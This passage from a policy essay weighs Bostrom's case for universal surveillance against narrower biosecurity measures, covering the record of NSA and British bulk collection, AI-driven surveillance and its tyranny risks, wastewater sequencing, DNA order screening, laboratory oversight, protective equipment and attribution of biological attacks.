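The board also concluded that the law didn't authorise the programme. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

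A narrower successor programme did little better. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes the board's review of the years 2015 to 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that drew on call records, only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led the FBI to look into a person, but it took no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules.

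British evidence is more favourable. In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined case studies from the country's intelligence agencies and found a "proven operational case" for three kinds of bulk collection. Other methods could sometimes have achieved the same results, but they would often have been slower, more dangerous or less effective. Anderson considered only whether the powers were useful, not whether Parliament should allow them or what safeguards they needed.

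The campaign group Liberty (2021) objects that the review was too rushed to bring in independent experts and give them security clearance. It wanted a full examination of whether targeted interception could have achieved the same results. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't show that Anderson's case studies were wrong.

The American and British findings are less contradictory than they seem. The American board studied whether one programme had helped to fight terrorism. Anderson considered several powers that the agencies also used against spies, hackers and child abusers, who leave more frequent traces than terrorists do. Neither review tested anything like the Panopticon. Call records might reveal a network of plotters but little about a person working alone, whereas Bostrom's cameras would record that person's hands and surroundings.

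Large terrorist plots are also rare, so even a useful programme would have had few chances to stop one. The American record is therefore fairly weak evidence that universal surveillance would fail, but it does not support the idea that collecting more data reliably exposes unknown attackers.

Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, complain that the security agencies have never published a full account of the costs and benefits of mass surveillance. They write that the NSA's examples of success regularly turn out to be wrong when examined. They make a similar complaint about Flock, a company that sells networked licence-plate cameras, whose data they say counts a police search that finds a match as a solved crime.

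### How AI changes the cost and reach

AI could make future surveillance programmes much more effective than the NSA's. Ball (2026) argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency used to collect far more data than it could analyse. It spent billions of dollars, but the only success it could show Congress was catching someone who donated $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group.

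Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for the Guardian, thinks this limit no longer exists. Language models can combine data from purchases, social media accounts and cameras, and analyse it as it arrives. He concludes that only policy and budgets now determine whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. It argues that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices and make it harder to tell who is responsible for them, but doesn't claim that AI created them. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and Britain exempts its own from many of the rules on AI.

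Much of the recent evidence concerns surveillance of people who pose no threat of mass murder. In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, Bondank (2026) writes that Flock promised to read licence plates but built a system that can track dissenters. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026) accuses the Trump administration of pooling personal data and singling out immigrants, protesters and political opponents for intense monitoring.

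Bondank writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and Epstein for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, so both are advocates. But they come from different political traditions, and both fear that governments will use surveillance tools against their critics.

None of this shows that AI can recognise someone planning a pandemic. Protesters are far easier to find, because they are numerous and often organise in public. Cheap AI surveillance could therefore become a powerful tool of political control long before it could reliably defend against rare attackers.

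### Could it lead to permanent tyranny?

A government that saw everything its citizens did might never lose power. If it ruled the whole world, no rival could defeat it and nobody could flee abroad. Ord counts such a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

This allows a rough comparison. Suppose universal surveillance removed all the existential risk from engineered pandemics, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The system would then be worth having only if it increased the risk of permanent tyranny by less than the risk it removed:

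| Estimate of the pandemic risk | Largest acceptable increase in the risk of tyranny |
|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 30 |
| XPT superforecasters | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fodor | 1 in 500,000 |

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the political risk, but after the dictatorships of the twentieth century, putting it below 1 in 10,000 would require great confidence in future governments. The comparison also leaves out pandemics that kill a billion people without ending civilisation, which strengthen the case for surveillance, and tyrannies that last for decades and then fall, which weaken it.

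Bostrom argues that a carefully designed surveillance system, begun in calm times, might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise build in a crisis. This is possible, but its designers can't choose who will control it 50 years later. Others suggest using extreme surveillance only until the most dangerous period has passed. That would work only if someone could make the government give up its powers, and nobody has explained how.

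The NSA's telephone programme offers some hope that a country can rein in surveillance. An appeals court rejected the programme's legal basis in 2015, and Congress ended the indiscriminate collection the same year, as Schneier and Cohn recount. But this happened about 14 years after the programme began, and the government officially confirmed its existence only after Snowden leaked classified documents to journalists. Under universal surveillance, an official might have seen him copying the files and stopped the leak.

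The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence that anyone at the NSA had used the records to blackmail or harass people. It still considered the danger more than theoretical, because the American government had abused personal information in the twentieth century. Even an agency that has behaved well may abuse such records if courts, elections and a free press no longer constrain it.

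### The watchers as a source of danger

Some would-be attackers might get jobs inside the system. If one person in a million were a would-be attacker, and the 170,000 officers in the earlier example were no different from anyone else, the chance that at least one officer was one would be about 16%. Background checks would lower that chance, but the job might also attract people who wanted to avoid detection.

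Critics of Bostrom also worry that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe might not use it for that purpose. The government would have to stay in power to watch everyone indefinitely, so it might seek weapons that nobody else had and suppress inventions that threatened its position. It could develop the technologies it was supposed to restrict. Interest groups would also try to influence it, just as they persuade existing governments to subsidise harmful industries.

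These are guesses about a hypothetical government, but the history of state weapons programmes makes them harder to dismiss. If the Soviet Union had monitored every citizen, its secret laboratories would still have been just as dangerous to the rest of the world.

### Could surveillance create more attackers?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that Bostrom pays too little attention to why people become willing to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie loses faith in humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death in front of her during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

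Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. If so, more surveillance could lead to more repression, which would make more people hate the world and prompt demands for still more surveillance. His main example is fictional and he gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Even if surveillance provoked many more people to plan attacks, a very accurate system might still do more good than harm. If surveillance multiplies the number of would-be attackers by k and misses a share m of them, more attackers will remain free than before only if k × m is greater than 1. A system that misses 0.1% would have to increase the number more than a thousandfold for that to happen, while one that misses half would only have to more than double it. Ćirković's worry is therefore most serious for the kind of system that governments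 could build soon, which might be intrusive enough to anger people and still miss many of the attackers.

Ćirković wants governments to oppose totalitarian movements and to deradicalise people before they become dangerous. The aim is to shrink what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom expects this to help little once a weapon is very easy to make. Ćirković thinks it could still delay a catastrophe, and that even an easily made weapon may require several people to cooperate.

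### Harm to dissent and science

People behave differently when they think someone is watching. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected the telephone programme to discourage lawful activity, because advocacy groups could no longer promise their members confidentiality and journalists' sources might stop calling. Constant video and sound recording would reveal far more than that programme's database, which held no conversations.

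Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that people who believe everything is recorded might become more guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. Such a society might also be slow to notice its errors, including those in the surveillance system, since few people would dare to point them out.

Universal surveillance would put particular pressure on biologists, because those who understand dangerous pathogens well enough to make vaccines would also set off a large share of the alarms. If enough of them moved to safer subjects to avoid suspicion, the world would be less able to respond to an attack that surveillance failed to prevent. Scientists already accept inspections in high-security laboratories, so closer monitoring at work needn't drive them away, but monitoring at home might.

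### Critics who doubt the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is becoming vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the harm done by small actors. Sandberg noted that assault rifles and nuclear weapons have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons require large support teams.

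The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the danger is already growing. It is less useful for predicting a sudden change, since a chart of weapons up to 1940 wouldn't have revealed the atomic bomb. Past weapons are also a poor guide to pathogens, because a disease can spread without further effort from the attacker.

Hanson also cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". If governments base their policies on one extreme scenario that calls for more control, they may overlook equally extreme scenarios that call for less. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers in stronger government as well as new benefits, and that the priority should be to make governments better at using their powers.

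Other critics want faster technological progress instead of tighter control. Suppose Bostrom's urn contains one black ball and one white ball, and the white ball is a defence against the black one. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes first, whereas if they draw both together, they get the defence at the same time as the danger. On this view, surveillance that slows research could increase the risk.

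This argument depends on a defence being available everywhere as soon as it is discovered. But someone may need to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The argument also depends on every dangerous invention having a defence, and nobody knows whether that is true. Still, the critics are right that blocking research can delay protection, and that officials may struggle to tell in advance which research would lead to it.

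Ćirković instead wants researchers to map possible technologies, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones (the "black balls") and avoid developing them. He objects to treating invention as a random draw from an urn. He argues that the map need not be complete, just as a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every detail of every part. Forecasters already use related methods in fields such as aerospace.

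His proposal would need no mass surveillance, but a good map of catastrophic technologies would be an information hazard. Someone would have to keep it secret, and the public would have little way to check the bans officials based on it.

### Revealing only a flagged result

Nielsen uses the term "provably beneficial surveillance" for a system that would suppress catastrophic risks without making people less free. He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. He is surprised that Apple, Google and the NSA have done relatively little harm to individuals, considering how much these organizations know about people.

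He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no real competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it means designers haven't yet tried some obvious improvements. But he wrote this in 2023, and more recent accounts of how American agencies use personal data are less reassuring.

Some of the technology for more private monitoring already exists. To find out which phones were near all three of a set of crime scenes, police would ordinarily obtain a list of every phone near each one. Cryptographers have developed a way to compare encrypted lists that reveals only the numbers appearing on all three. Airport scanners similarly let security staff open only the bags that look suspicious.

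These methods work well when the authorities know exactly what they are looking for, such as a telephone number on a list. No such test can tell whether a biologist intends to kill people, so the system would have to rely on a judgement. Everyone it wrongly flagged would lose their privacy, which in the earlier example means eight million people after a single check.

Encryption also doesn't limit what the system can search for. A government could add protest or political organising to the list of suspicious activities without changing the technology. Bostrom wants to put independent bodies in charge of permission, but they would help only while they remained independent.

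### Letting citizens watch the officials

Under universal surveillance, mutual transparency would let citizens see what officials recorded, whom they investigated and why. This could expose blackmail or political targeting without depending on an official being brave enough to leak documents. Nielsen lists David Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society* among the works related to his own idea.

But people who can see an abuse may still be unable to stop it. A citizen can film an unlawful arrest and still end up in prison if the courts obey the police. Openness also exposes ordinary people to one another, so an employer or a violent former partner might learn things that only the state knew before.

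In biosecurity, the recordings that officials most need to study could show dangerous laboratory work, and publishing them might teach others how to do it. Officials would therefore have to keep some of their most important decisions secret, and the public would have to trust them in the cases where mistakes mattered most.

### Waiting for a clear warning

A government could instead promise not to build the system unless a specific danger appeared. This would avoid the loss of liberty if the danger never came. It would work best if the first attacks were small, or if scientists understood a new technology years before anyone could misuse it.

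But Bostrom doubts that a warning would come early enough for governments to build the system. With a pathogen, the first clear warning might be the catastrophe itself. Less dramatic evidence may be inconclusive, since specialists still disagree about how much AI helps people carry out dangerous laboratory work.

A clear warning could also lead to worse decisions. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed several cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The hypothetical system at the start of this section would flag about a thousand innocent people per plotter.

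The American response to the September 2001 attacks was much milder, but it shows how a government may act after a shock. According to Schneier and Cohn, fear that anyone could be an enemy led officials to try to watch everyone. They began the telephone programme on presidential authority alone and kept it secret for years. Legislators could reduce this danger by deciding before a crisis what evidence would justify emergency monitoring and when it would have to end, but a frightened legislature could quickly change those rules.

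## Can narrower monitoring and protection do the job?

Governments can monitor pathogens, DNA sales and laboratories without watching everyone, and they can protect people from a disease regardless of who released it. Several biosecurity plans from 2026 arrange such measures in layers, so an attack that gets past one layer may still fail at the next. The layers in *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) are delay, detect, withstand and combat. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, says that a RAND report from August contains nine measures. *Deterrence by Resilience*, also from August and published by Harvard's Belfer Center, covers everything from prevention to recovery, and none of its main recommendations involves watching the whole population.

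### How sequencing can reveal an unknown pathogen

An ordinary laboratory test looks for one pathogen, or a few, that somebody already knows about. Metagenomic sequencing can also find new ones, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample. With wastewater, it works roughly like this:

1. Staff collect sewage from a treatment plant or an airliner.
2. A machine reads millions or billions of short fragments of genetic material, whatever organism they come from.
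3. Software compares the fragments with known organisms and sets aside the harmless majority, most of them from bacteria.
4. Analysts look for relatives of dangerous pathogens, signs of engineering, or an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common from one sample to the next.

The last of these clues requires no knowledge of the pathogen, because the traces it leaves increase as the epidemic grows. One sewage sample covers everyone connected to the sewer, including people who feel well, without identifying any of them. Samples from travellers cover fewer people but may detect a disease as it enters a country.

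How early a system detects an outbreak depends largely on how much genetic material it sequences. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, one in ten million fragments in its sewage comes from the new virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments should find about 100 from the virus. At 0.1% infected it should find about ten, and at 0.01% one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. It would have to read ten billion fragments to find about 100 from the virus when 0.1% of the city is infected.

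Detecting an outbreak at a tenth of the size therefore takes about ten times as much sequencing. Published estimates of the real fraction differ by orders of magnitude, even for the same virus, partly because laboratories prepare samples differently. This makes the cost of a sensitive national system very uncertain, and means that better sample preparation could save more money than cheaper machines.

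False alarms are much easier to manage than in a system that watches people. If a country tested 1,000 sites every week and 0.1% of the tests gave a false alarm, analysts would have about one a week to investigate. They could usually resolve it by testing a second sample, and nobody would come under suspicion in the meantime.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national wastewater programme in 2020 and began testing arriving air travellers who volunteered in 2021. Most routine wastewater tests still look for specific known diseases. SecureBio, the organisation that helped run the virology test for AI models, has sequenced sewage from several American cities to search for unknown pathogens.

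The Belfer Center wants Congress to turn such efforts into a permanent national system. The law would set how much of the country the system must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. A trust fund would pay for it over several years, with extra money released automatically in an emergency. This is sensible because a system that looks for rare events is easy to cut when it has found nothing for years.

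### What is ten days' warning worth?

If the number of infections doubles every T days, the time it takes to grow from a share a of the population to a larger share b is:

T × log<sub>2</sub>(b / a)

If infections double every three days, they take 3.32 doublings, or about ten days, to grow from 0.1% to 1% of the population. A system that detects the disease at 0.1% therefore gives about ten days' more warning than one that detects it at 1%. In a city of a million people, officials would start with 1,000 infections instead of 10,000. But if the first system's laboratory takes a week longer to report its results than the other system does, the gain falls to about three days.

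Ten days is not enough time to develop a vaccine. If nothing slowed the disease, it would have infected nearly everyone about a month after it reached 0.1% of the population. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to develop a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days, but Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. The next table assumes that a vaccine is ready 100 days after detection and shows how many people the disease would have infected by then.

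| Doubling time after detection | Infected if detected at 0.1% | Infected if detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| 30 days | About 1% | About 10% |

With no other measures, the earlier warning makes no difference to the outcome. If masks, distancing and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to 30 days, the outbreak takes 100 days instead of ten to grow from 0.1% to 1%. The earlier warning then provides 90 more days and spares about 9% of the population from infection before the vaccine arrives. Disease surveillance is therefore far more useful to a society with protective equipment ready than to one without it.

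These shares apply to one monitored population. If an outbreak began in a city with good surveillance, officials might catch it while almost nobody elsewhere was infected, but an outbreak that began somewhere without surveillance could spread widely before a distant system detected it.

Somebody must also act on the warning. A few unfamiliar genetic fragments in a sewage sample are weak grounds for closing an airport, and waiting for better evidence uses up the time the system was built to gain. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to respond to weak signals with cheap steps, such as taking more samples and testing hospital patients.

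### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. Synthesis screening is meant to stop these companies from supplying a dangerous pathogen's genetic material to someone who shouldn't have it. Companies began checking orders in the mid-2000s, and the US government first issued guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

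The company compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Under the US guidance described in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness agency ASPR, everyone involved should also keep records when such a sequence is transferred. These records may help investigators after an attack, even if nobody noticed anything wrong at the time.

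Screening orders causes far fewer false alarms than universal surveillance would. If suppliers received ten million orders a year and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, they would have 10,000 orders to check. A system that assessed all of humanity with the same error rate would wrongly flag eight million people in a single pass. Suppliers can also resolve false alarms more easily, because a vaccine laboratory can usually prove that it is one.

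Only one of the four largest jurisdictions considered here has a binding national or supranational rule on screening, and it is still phasing the rule in.

| Jurisdiction | Status in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal life-science funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
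| European Union | Proposed law from December 2025 | Nobody yet, but it would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, though major suppliers say they follow an industry standard |

The information on Britain, the EU and China comes from Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). They expect the EU to adopt its law in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

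Under the new American policy, federally funded researchers may buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised.

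The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test whether the screening works, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

The policy doesn't apply to privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that such work makes up 25% of American research on human pathogens. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers the whole market, and to pass it soon after the new Congress begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than the present policy, which any later president can revise.

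Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026, biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of it. Major American suppliers support it too, because careful companies now have to compete with any that save money by skipping the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could also benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and therefore want a competitive market in outside screening services.

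An American law could have effects abroad, because the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, but this depends on suppliers using the same checks for all their customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the writers' organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Sentinel Bio also wants attackers to be unable to tell from public information which suppliers are weak. This aim limits how closely outsiders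 can check whether the system works, which is a milder form of the problem with secret arguments about extinction.

### Licensing laboratories and vetting staff

Licences and inspections let a government know which laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, and vetting can keep a person with violent plans from working there. The United States requires laboratories to register before they handle certain pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold listed pathogens and lets the police ask who has access to them. China requires government approval for its high-security laboratories. EU law sets safety standards for protecting workers from biological agents, and member states enforce those standards.

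In August 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetically modified material to all biological hazards and removing paperwork for low-risk work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public until 19 October to respond, so the proposal isn't yet binding. The Belfer Center wants risk-based rules to apply to every laboratory, including "cloud labs" that run experiments for remote customers.

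Bostrom would consider going further and having a small number of closely monitored companies supply all synthetic DNA, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He also mentions licences for amateur biologists and limits on access to some of the newest instruments. The American policy is less strict, because laboratories may keep their machines as long as each job is checked. Bostrom's version would be easier to supervise, but the few suppliers could charge more, and research everywhere would suffer if one of them had to close.

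Vetting can't detect someone who changes after being hired. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army institute who had authorised access to the bacteria. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had already passed the kind of control meant to stop such people.

### Can scientists agree not to do something?

Some research might be so dangerous that nobody should do it, however secure the laboratory. The clearest recent test of this idea is mirror life, the hypothetical mirror-image organisms mentioned earlier. In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, in an article in *Science* published along with the 300-page report on the subject. Some of the 38 had previously worked towards creating such organisms.

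The article's signatories asked that nobody make mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous, and they recommended that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not ask chemists to stop studying individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines. The article was a recommendation that bound nobody beyond its signatories, and no government had signed it.

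The United States has since adopted part of this recommendation. In July 2026, the White House stopped federal funding for mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's article on the new rules, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article adds that no government has outlawed the research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it.

So far the restraint seems to have held, but it hasn't been tested hard. The scientists thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so few laboratories had to give up work they could have done. Nobody was close to selling a product either, and a mirror organism would endanger the people who made it as much as anyone else. The agreement shows that scientists can recognise a danger before it exists and persuade a major funder to act, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would give up research that was already producing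 results.

The rest of the July policy has been more contentious. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, most of them gain-of-function work, and restricts some research abroad. It also replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about what the research might lead to (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Researchers must go through more review and reporting, and some projects will need an independent assessment, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

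A judgement about consequences can cover dangers that nobody listed, but its outcome is harder to predict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply the new US policy on risky pathogen research in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy's purpose is to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Both comments appear in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

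The projects already on hold give some support to Gronvall's worry. Huxiu reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 while it prepared the policy, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. If the rules stop work on treatments without preventing a pandemic, they will weaken the defences described below. The policy also covers only federally funded research, and the White House would need Congress to regulate private work.

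### Protection against any attacker

Protective equipment doesn't depend on finding the attacker or identifying the pathogen. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other, on average. If each would normally infect R others, protective measures must block more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

Stopping an outbreak from growing requires blocking 67% of transmission if the disease has an R of 3, and 90% if it has an R of 10. Two measures that each halve transmission would together block 75% if their effects were independent, which is enough for the first disease but not the second. Measures that fall short can still slow an outbreak until a vaccine is ready.

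A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air a person breathes in. The common N95 type must stop at least 95% of test particles, although a poor fit lets in more. Respirators could matter most for essential workers, whose absence might set off a wider collapse. If a government bought a $50 reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers, it would pay $2.5 billion once, or about a tenth of what the United States spends on biodefence each year. Bostrom's tags, at his hypothetical price, would cost more than $1 trillion every year.

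Cleaner indoor air protects people even when they forget to wear a mask or don't know there is an outbreak. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light inactivates pathogens. In a well-mixed room, the amount of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which these measures clean the air. If a classroom's ventilation replaces its air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of six more changes an hour, the concentration falls to a quarter. People who sit close together may still infect one another, because they breathe each other's air before the filter can clean it.

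Masks and filters need no information about the pathogen, but vaccines and drugs do. The Belfer Center therefore wants to develop prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause epidemics, so that scientists would have to adapt a vaccine instead of starting from nothing. It also proposes two ways to save time in a crisis:

- Large hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start, with contracts already in place.
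- Private companies would promise laboratory, computing and manufacturing capacity in advance, much as American airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies.

Whether prototype vaccines would help against an engineered pathogen depends on how new it is. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), a virus researcher argues that present AI tools can help people change existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones. He concludes that the best defence is being able to counter known viruses, with a few AI-specific additions. If he is right, preparing for natural pandemics also covers much of the near-term risk from engineered ones. His argument is weakest for the extreme pathogens that worry Ord, which might have no close natural relative. The masks and filters matter more against these.

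Scharfman and Strahle fear that defenders will fall behind because AI models improve much faster than people can build physical defences. A country can't refit its schools and offices in a few months. But a filter that removes particles from the air doesn't become obsolete each time an AI model improves, so defenders who start early enough don't need to match every advance by attackers.

None of this equipment is useful if it stays in a warehouse or nobody has tested it. Covid-19 showed that the public may also come to resent masks, particularly when the disease is mild for most people, but clean air avoids that problem.

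### Deterring states by identifying attackers

A government that expects others to trace an attack back to it has a reason not to launch one. Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* points out that attribution is harder for biological attacks than for nuclear ones. Nuclear deterrence works partly because the victim would know almost at once who had attacked. A disease may spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack, and by then people in many countries may be carrying it.

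It took the FBI almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax case, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not conclusive. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute after nearly seven years. A government considering a covert attack might reasonably expect to avoid punishment for a long time.

The Belfer Center thinks better science could change that expectation. An American intelligence research programme called FELIX has developed ways to detect signs that someone engineered an organism. The Belfer Center wants the government to put FELIX into permanent use and build a reference library of the signs that different laboratories leave. The DNA suppliers' records could then help investigators connect a pathogen with its maker.

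*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* compares many proposed safeguards by how feasible and effective they seem, and the seven groups it recommends include better disease surveillance and attribution. INSS's *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* treats accurate attribution and a timely response as essential to deterrence, and recommends more sensors and genetic monitoring to support them.

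However, a mistaken attribution might start a war, for example if investigators blamed a country for a natural outbreak. Governments would need a method of attribution that other countries trusted, and they would have to admit when the evidence was unclear. An attacker who expects a 50% chance of being blamed may still be deterred if the punishment is severe, but a victim should be much surer than that before retaliating.

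Preparation can also deter an attack. An enemy gains little from releasing a pathogen if the target detects it quickly and keeps functioning. The Belfer Center calls this "deterrence by resilience", and the RAND report that Owens describes also treats public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence. This could plausibly deter a state that wants a military advantage. It would do little to deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, though the same preparations would reduce the number of victims.

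### Bostrom's reply: protection is only partial

If these measures make a devastating pandemic unlikely, universal surveillance is not needed to prevent one. Bostrom accepts this reasoning. He describes periods of vulnerability that begin when someone discovers a cheap means of mass destruction and can end when people find an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage.

He replies that targeted measures give "partial protection against a limited set of possible black balls". Checking DNA orders, for instance, does nothing about a destructive invention that needs no DNA. This is a fair point about technology as a whole, but it is less persuasive about engineered pandemics, because a government can adopt measures designed for disease without claiming that they would stop every other danger.

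Even for pandemics, the narrower measures might not be enough if very many people could make a catastrophic pathogen. Suppose everyone willing and able to release one tries once, and we want the total chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1%. The table shows the highest chance of success each attempt could have.

| Willing people who are able to attack | Highest acceptable chance of success for each |
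|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 800 |
| 80 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

Access controls reduce the number of people able to attempt an attack, and protection reduces the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe. As long as only a few of the people who want to cause a catastrophe are able to try, imperfect protection can still keep the risk low. If all 8,000 members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual could attack, masks and vaccines would have to stop almost every attempt from becoming a catastrophe, and no published evidence suggests that they could.

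But universal surveillance is only partial protection too. The hypothetical system in the previous section missed eight of the 8,000 attackers, so keeping the total risk below 1% would still require defences that limited each one's chance of success to 1 in 800. Protective equipment and vaccines would therefore be needed even with surveillance. It makes sense to develop them first, since they also help against natural disease and give a government much less power over its critics than surveillance would.

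RAND researchers have concluded that biology currently favours attackers over defenders, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. The commentary notes one advantage for defenders, who have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers must work in secret. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds. If she is right, defenders still have some time to use their advantage.

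Participants at an April 2026 workshop thought governments would have to accept some insecurity and manage the risks of biology instead of trying to eliminate them, according to a summary by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This aim is reasonable if the worst likely pandemic would kill millions and leave everyone else able to recover. It is much harder to accept for someone who thinks a single release could kill most of humanity.

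## Can states coordinate well enough?

Most of the measures in the previous section are national, and a pathogen released in a country without them could still spread to countries that have them. Safety from an engineered pandemic therefore depends partly on cooperation between governments that distrust one another. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans governments from making such weapons, and two health agreements under the World Health Organization (WHO) deal with outbreaks of any cause.

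### Why the least careful state matters most

Economists call a problem "weakest-link" when everyone's safety depends on whoever does least. The usual example is a low-lying island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is.

Containing a dangerous pathogen can depend on the least careful country. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that "a pathogen threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere". Suppose, using invented numbers, that 194 countries each have a 0.01% chance per year of letting a catastrophic pathogen escape, and that one careless country has a 5% chance. The careless country would then be more likely to let one escape than all the others combined.

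| Change | Chance of at least one escape in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| The 194 careful countries eliminate their risk | 5.0% |
| The careless country halves its risk | 4.4% |

The careless country can reduce the total risk more by halving its own risk than all the others can by eliminating theirs. But it has little incentive to do this, because it would pay the whole cost and receive only a small part of the benefit. The others might gain by paying for its improvements, if they could check how it spent the money.

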